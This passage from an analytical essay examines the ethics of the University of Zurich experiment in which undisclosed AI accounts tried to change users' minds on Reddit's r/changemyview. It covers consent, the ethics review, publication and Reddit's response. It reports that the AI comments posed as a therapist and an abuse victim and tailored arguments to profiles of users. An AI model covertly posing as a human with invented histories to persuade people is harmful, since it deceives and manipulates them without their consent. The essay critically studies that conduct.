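The experiment's clearest failing is that the researchers did not get permission. Hurst compared the forum to a school, where a researcher asks the administration before approaching the pupils. She said she would have required both the moderators' authorisation and a debriefing. She acknowledged that hindsight made judgement easier and that she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a therapist or an abuse victim.

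The researchers never asked the moderators for permission, and the moderators say they would have refused. A defender might object that requiring permission gives unelected volunteers a veto over research the public needs. Gilbert accepts a limited form of that argument. She thinks a transgender researcher studying transphobia may be justified in concealing the project from a hostile community, because asking permission could bring harassment. The Zurich researchers, by contrast, were dealing with moderators who regularly helped academics. If they expected a refusal, they could have looked for a forum willing to host the study.

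The researchers also argued that they had respected the spirit of the rule against bots, since a person had reviewed and posted each comment. But the rule covers undisclosed AI text, and having a person post a comment does not disclose that AI wrote it. Sprumont considered the deliberate rule-breaking a separate wrong from the deception, because members' trust in one another depended on the rules. The researchers told users that Reddit's automated spam filters had hidden the posts of most of their accounts within the first two weeks. Although this was not a judgment on the research, it was an early warning and a good time to ask for permission.

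### The Facebook comparison

Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told The Atlantic that the Zurich experiment was the worst violation of internet research ethics she had ever seen, "no contest". The other obvious candidate is Facebook's emotional contagion study. For a week in 2012, the company changed how much positive and negative content appeared in some users' News Feeds to see whether this affected their own posts, and found a slight effect. The study drew wide criticism in 2014, and Facebook later admitted that it had gone about it the wrong way.

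Facebook changed which posts from real friends its users saw. The Zurich researchers posted new comments from invented people and addressed them to particular individuals, without permission from the platform or the forum. Fiesler thought the Reddit case was worse and said it "felt a lot more personal". But Facebook had less of an excuse in one respect, because its users had not asked anyone to influence their moods, whereas original posters on r/changemyview had asked people to change their minds.

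In the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment plainly unethical. But they fear that companies will use it as a reason to restrict outside researchers, as they say happened after the Facebook scandal. Platforms cite privacy and the risk of unethical research when they limit outsiders' work, while continuing to experiment on their own users. The three suspect that companies are running many more unethical AI experiments with even less oversight.

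They want ethics boards and journals to be more vigilant, and they want laws requiring anyone who experiments on the public to be transparent about it. That seems the right response, because if the scandal only stopped academics from studying covert AI persuasion, platforms and propagandists would be best placed to study it.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides think covert AI persuasion is a real danger. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who said the experiment had left him feeling violated, told Ho that the researchers were right about the challenges of AI and probably well-meaning. Another critic, the Oxford bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou, told Ho that research of high social value can justify deception.

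The deeper disagreement is over the purpose of consent. If consent is meant to protect people from harm, a harmless study can sometimes go ahead without it, and "little harm" is a serious defence. Kerasidou also described consent as a matter of respect for people and their autonomy. On that view, researchers wrong people by using them without asking, even if nobody suffers. The moderators took a similar position, writing that even a properly designed study conducted this way would be unethical.

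Some critics take a position between these two. Munger judges a field experiment by whether the treatment is ethical. Covert comments that made honest arguments without invented personal histories might have been defensible by that standard, though the moderators would still have objected to them. Munger also resented the use of a carefully maintained human forum for such a test.

Evidence of harm could change the mind of anyone who thinks the consequences matter. Researchers could ask the affected OPs, with their consent, whether the comments or the later disclosure distressed them. They could also check whether regular members now write fewer replies, or accuse one another of being bots more often, than members of similar forums. They would need the comparison because AI text has spread to other forums too since 2025. Gilbert feared for the forum's future, and such a study could test that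 prediction and possibly prove it wrong.

The claim that the deception was necessary can also be tested. If a general warning that some comments come from AI barely changes how people respond, the researchers could have asked for consent and lost little realism. The experiments on AI labels and warnings described earlier suggest this is the case, though their participants had all signed up for a study. If forum users instead dismissed every comment they suspected of being AI, the case for secrecy would be much stronger, but that still wouldn't explain why the accounts had to pose as victims of abuse.

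## The ethics review, the university's response and the decision not to publish

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich reviewed the experiment about seven months before it began and advised the researchers to obey the platform's rules. The researchers broke those rules, and the committee had no power to stop them. The researchers have said the committee approved their approach. The university has said the committee only gave advice and the researchers alone were responsible.

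### What the committee advised

The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received the application in April 2024. The application covered four studies on whether AI could reduce polarization in "value-based political discourse". According to Swissinfo, only the Reddit study involved AI bots.

The university said in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) that the committee had considered the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

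The advice about informing participants allowed some discretion, since researchers could argue that they had to wait until the end of the study to tell anyone. But the only ways to follow the advice about the rules were to disclose the AI, find another forum or drop the study.

The researchers described the review very differently. In March 2025, they told the moderators that they were writing as a disclosure step in a study the university's review board had approved, and gave the approval number, 24.04.01. Ho reported that they later told users the committee had "acknowledged that prior consent was impractical".

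The university has not released the committee's opinion. Under the committee's rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), it can judge a project positively, negatively, or positively on condition that the researchers make certain changes. An approval number suggests that the opinion was positive. If it had no conditions, the researchers could fairly say that they had approval and had only ignored some suggestions. If obeying the platform's rules was a condition, they lost the approval as soon as they posted an undisclosed AI comment. The university's word "recommendations" suggests that this was only advice, but "fully complied with" sounds more like a condition.

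### Did Swiss law require approval?

The university's statement that the advice was not binding seems to describe Swiss law correctly. The Human Research Act, in force since 2014, covers research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. Such research needs approval from the ethics committee of the researchers' canton, the Swiss equivalent of a state. An experiment on whether AI comments change people's opinions about teachers' pay is not research on disease or the body. The University of Zurich's *Research involving Human Beings* says there is "no legal requirement for an ethical examination" of studies outside the Act. Researchers can still ask their faculty's committee for one, for example because a funder or a publisher wants it.

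The Act's scope is not entirely clear. In its guidance for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the faculty's ethics committee says that for much of the faculty's research it can't determine definitively whether the cantonal committee has to be involved. But it treats a study's aim as decisive and notes that research using only behavioural data usually falls outside the Act. By those criteria, the Reddit experiment very probably needed no binding review.

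The Zurich committee can't block a study, according to the university's account in The Atlantic. But the researchers called it an "Institutional Review Board", the American term for a committee that can, and the moderators used the term too. A moderator who read that such a board had approved the experiment would naturally have assumed that the board could have blocked it.

None of this made the experiment lawful. Data protection law and Reddit's user agreement applied regardless of what the committee thought.

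### The switch to personalized arguments

The moderators also accused the researchers of running a different study from the one the committee had seen. They said the committee had authorised "values based arguments", but the researchers switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" during the experiment without consulting it again.

This would have been a substantial change. A model can presumably write a values-based reply to the post about teachers' pay using only the post and a principle to appeal to, such as fairness, but for a personalized reply it also needs a profile of the poster.

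In their correspondence with the moderators, the researchers had mentioned a provision for group applications. The rules of procedure do include one, which lets researchers submit several related studies together and describe each in as much detail as they have at the time. If they later make a change that could raise ethical concerns, they "should" apply for an amendment. To check whether a change could raise such concerns, they return to the faculty's checklist for applicants. They should apply if they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question they previously answered "no".

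A checklist like this can detect a new type of risk but may miss a worse version of one that the researchers have already declared. If they had told the committee in April 2024 that they would deceive participants, giving the AI a fake history of abuse would have made the deception worse, but the answer to a question about deception would still have been "yes". Adding profiling, however, would probably have changed the answer to any question about sensitive personal data if the original plan involved no guesses about ethnicity or politics.

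The moderators' charge is plausible but unproven, because the rules do not include the checklist and the application is not public. Retraction Watch could not establish whether the researchers had changed their approach because of the committee's opinion or for another reason.

The moderators thought the group provision carried "a high risk of abuse". Their concern is reasonable, because the researchers decide for themselves whether a change needs another review. The committee states this explicitly in its 2025 guidance. It also says there that it will not register a study once data collection has begun, so a team that misjudges its own change cannot correct the mistake afterwards.

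### Who was responsible?

Before the moderators went public on 26 April 2025, the committee's chair told them that a careful investigation had taken place and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. A university media officer confirmed the warning to Retraction Watch on 29 April.

The university then gave Swissinfo an account that is hard to reconcile with this. It said the lead researcher worked there when the committee reviewed the project but left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. It also said that none of its researchers or students was involved in the project while it ran, and that responsibility for the experiment and its publication therefore lay with the project's researchers.

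It is unclear why the university would formally warn someone who no longer worked there, or what effect the warning would have. Perhaps the principal investigator on the application was not the lead researcher but someone still employed in Zurich who took no part in the experiment. The university has not said so. It had also told 404 Media that it could not disclose "the department where the research took place", an odd description of research done by people outside the university.

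The committee accepts an application if at least one applicant belongs to the faculty, and a positive opinion is valid for up to 48 months. Its rules do not cover applicants who leave. By the university's account, a researcher could therefore leave in September with an approval number, start posting in November and cite the approval to the moderators in March, with nobody at the university supervising the work.

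The researchers bear most of the responsibility, since they ran the experiment and knew which rules they were breaking. But the university's defence is weaker than it sounds, because its committee had identified the study as exceptionally challenging and its rules included no later check on whether the researchers had followed the advice.

### The dispute over publication

In their complaint, the moderators asked the university to advise against publishing the study and to do whatever it could to prevent publication. They also asked for a public apology, an internal review, stronger oversight of AI experiments on people, and a requirement that researchers get moderators' permission before interacting with users.

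The committee replied that it had no legal authority to block publication. It also said that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It isn't clear whose judgement this was, because the moderators' post attributes the passage to the university when quoting it and to the researchers a few paragraphs later. If the committee was repeating the researchers' estimate of the harm, its opinion was not much of an independent assessment.

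The moderators answered that publication "would dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers". If a team can break a forum's rules, apologise and still publish, the next team has a reason to do the same. The moderators wanted to deter researchers from doing this, and thought that losing the paper was a reasonable deterrent.

Withholding publication makes sense as a deterrent to academics, because publications are much of what they work for. It doesn't deter propagandists, but the moderators never suggested that it would. The university's argument for allowing publication depended on the importance of the insights, but the experiment couldn't separate the effect of good arguments from that of invented life stories, which made it a poor candidate for an exception.

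But not publishing also left the results without peer review. The Atlantic pointed out that the researchers' claim to have surpassed all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness will probably never be fully assessed. Peer reviewers could have asked what happened to the human comments on the 583 discarded posts, or demanded the data. The headline figures had already reached the press, and nobody outside the team could check them.

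### Withdrawal and apology

The researchers first defended the experiment in public, telling users that "ethical scientific conduct, user safety and transparency" had guided every decision. By 29 April, within days of the moderators' announcement, the university was telling reporters that the researchers had decided not to publish.

One of the researchers wrote to Giovanni Spitale, a University of Zurich scholar who studies AI-written disinformation, that the team was receiving "dozens of death threats". The researcher asked Spitale to keep their identity secret for the safety of their family. Spitale, who showed the message to The Atlantic, opposes experimenting on Reddit users without their knowledge. The threats are a good reason for the university and the moderators to withhold the researchers' names.

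The apology quoted by Research Live was fuller than the earlier one but still limited. The researchers said they had acted in good faith and that the community's reactions "have made us regret the discomfort that the study may have caused", but they did not concede that they should have asked for consent. Still, they had now apologised and abandoned the paper, both of which they had refused to do in March. The moderators had also wanted an apology from the university itself, but its statements to Retraction Watch, 404 Media and Research Live did not include one.

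Some of the experiment's material remained public after the researchers promised to stop using the data. When they closed access to the online draft, Retraction Watch replaced its link with a copy it had downloaded. The archive of AI comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed is also still online. Jaidka and Ahmed considered their study exempt from ethics review because the posts were not written by humans and contained no personally identifiable information. That is mostly reasonable, although some of the comments quote the people they were answering. The archive doesn't include the experimental conditions, so outsiders can't use it to recalculate the results.

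### Investigations without a published result

At the end of April 2025 the university announced that it would investigate the incident in detail and review how it assesses such studies. This was apparently a further inquiry, since the committee had already told the moderators that an investigation had taken place. The university does not appear to have published any findings.

It also promised a stricter review process, in which the committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments on their platforms. According to a University of Lausanne summary of Swiss press coverage, the University of Zurich promised "firmer recommendations", which would still not be binding. The committee's guidance from September 2025, five months after the scandal, includes no instruction to consult online communities, though the committee may have put one in its separate checklist.

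However, the guidance requires researchers to explain any deception to participants immediately after data collection ends. If they collected the data covertly, they must also get each participant's written consent before using it. Under those rules, the Zurich team would have had to write to hundreds of original posters and leave out the data of everyone who refused or never replied. It is unclear whether the same rules were in place when the committee reviewed the project in April 2024.

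Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner for the canton of Zurich, told Swissinfo that she was concerned by media reports of possible violations of data protection law, particularly through the profiling of users. She had not opened a formal investigation because she first had to establish whether the university or individual researchers had carried out the experiment. Cantonal commissioners in Switzerland supervise public bodies such as universities, while a federal commissioner deals with private individuals, so the answer could determine whether she had jurisdiction.

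The researchers may have processed personal data, though they could argue that Reddit users are pseudonymous. Under the committee's own guidance, a combination of fairly specific characteristics is personal data if it fits only a few people. A guess that someone is a progressive white man aged 25 to 34 fits millions, but the researchers' system derived that guess from a particular account's posting history, which might mention an employer or a home town. No authority appears to have announced a data protection case since.

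### Reddit's response

Reddit banned the accounts and removed their comments. It planned to send formal legal demands to both the university and the research team, but Ben Lee, its chief legal officer, did not respond when the Washington Post asked what they would involve. Reddit does not appear to have disclosed the demands since, or announced a lawsuit or settlement.

Reddit told Research Live that it had refined its automated detection tools as a result of the incident. In early May 2025 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that outside companies would help to verify that users were human. *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify* (Gülen, 2025) linked the plan to the experiment. In the announcement, as quoted by Social Media Today, Huffman also cited "evolving regulatory requirements", including the need in some places to know whether a user is an adult, so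 the experiment was probably not the only reason for the plan.

A detailed policy followed on 25 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), Reddit would label accounts that use automation in permitted ways, keep removing spam bots and ask selected accounts to verify that a human was behind them. Huffman said these requests would be rare and go to accounts that seemed "fishy", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Users could verify with a passkey or Apple's Face ID, and Reddit might restrict accounts that failed. In November 2026, Reddit still asked for proof only when it suspected a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

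These checks might not have stopped the Zurich experiment. The researchers said a person posted every comment, and that person could have passed a face scan. Such checks make it harder to run thousands of unattended bots, but they can't show whether whoever passes them wrote the comment.
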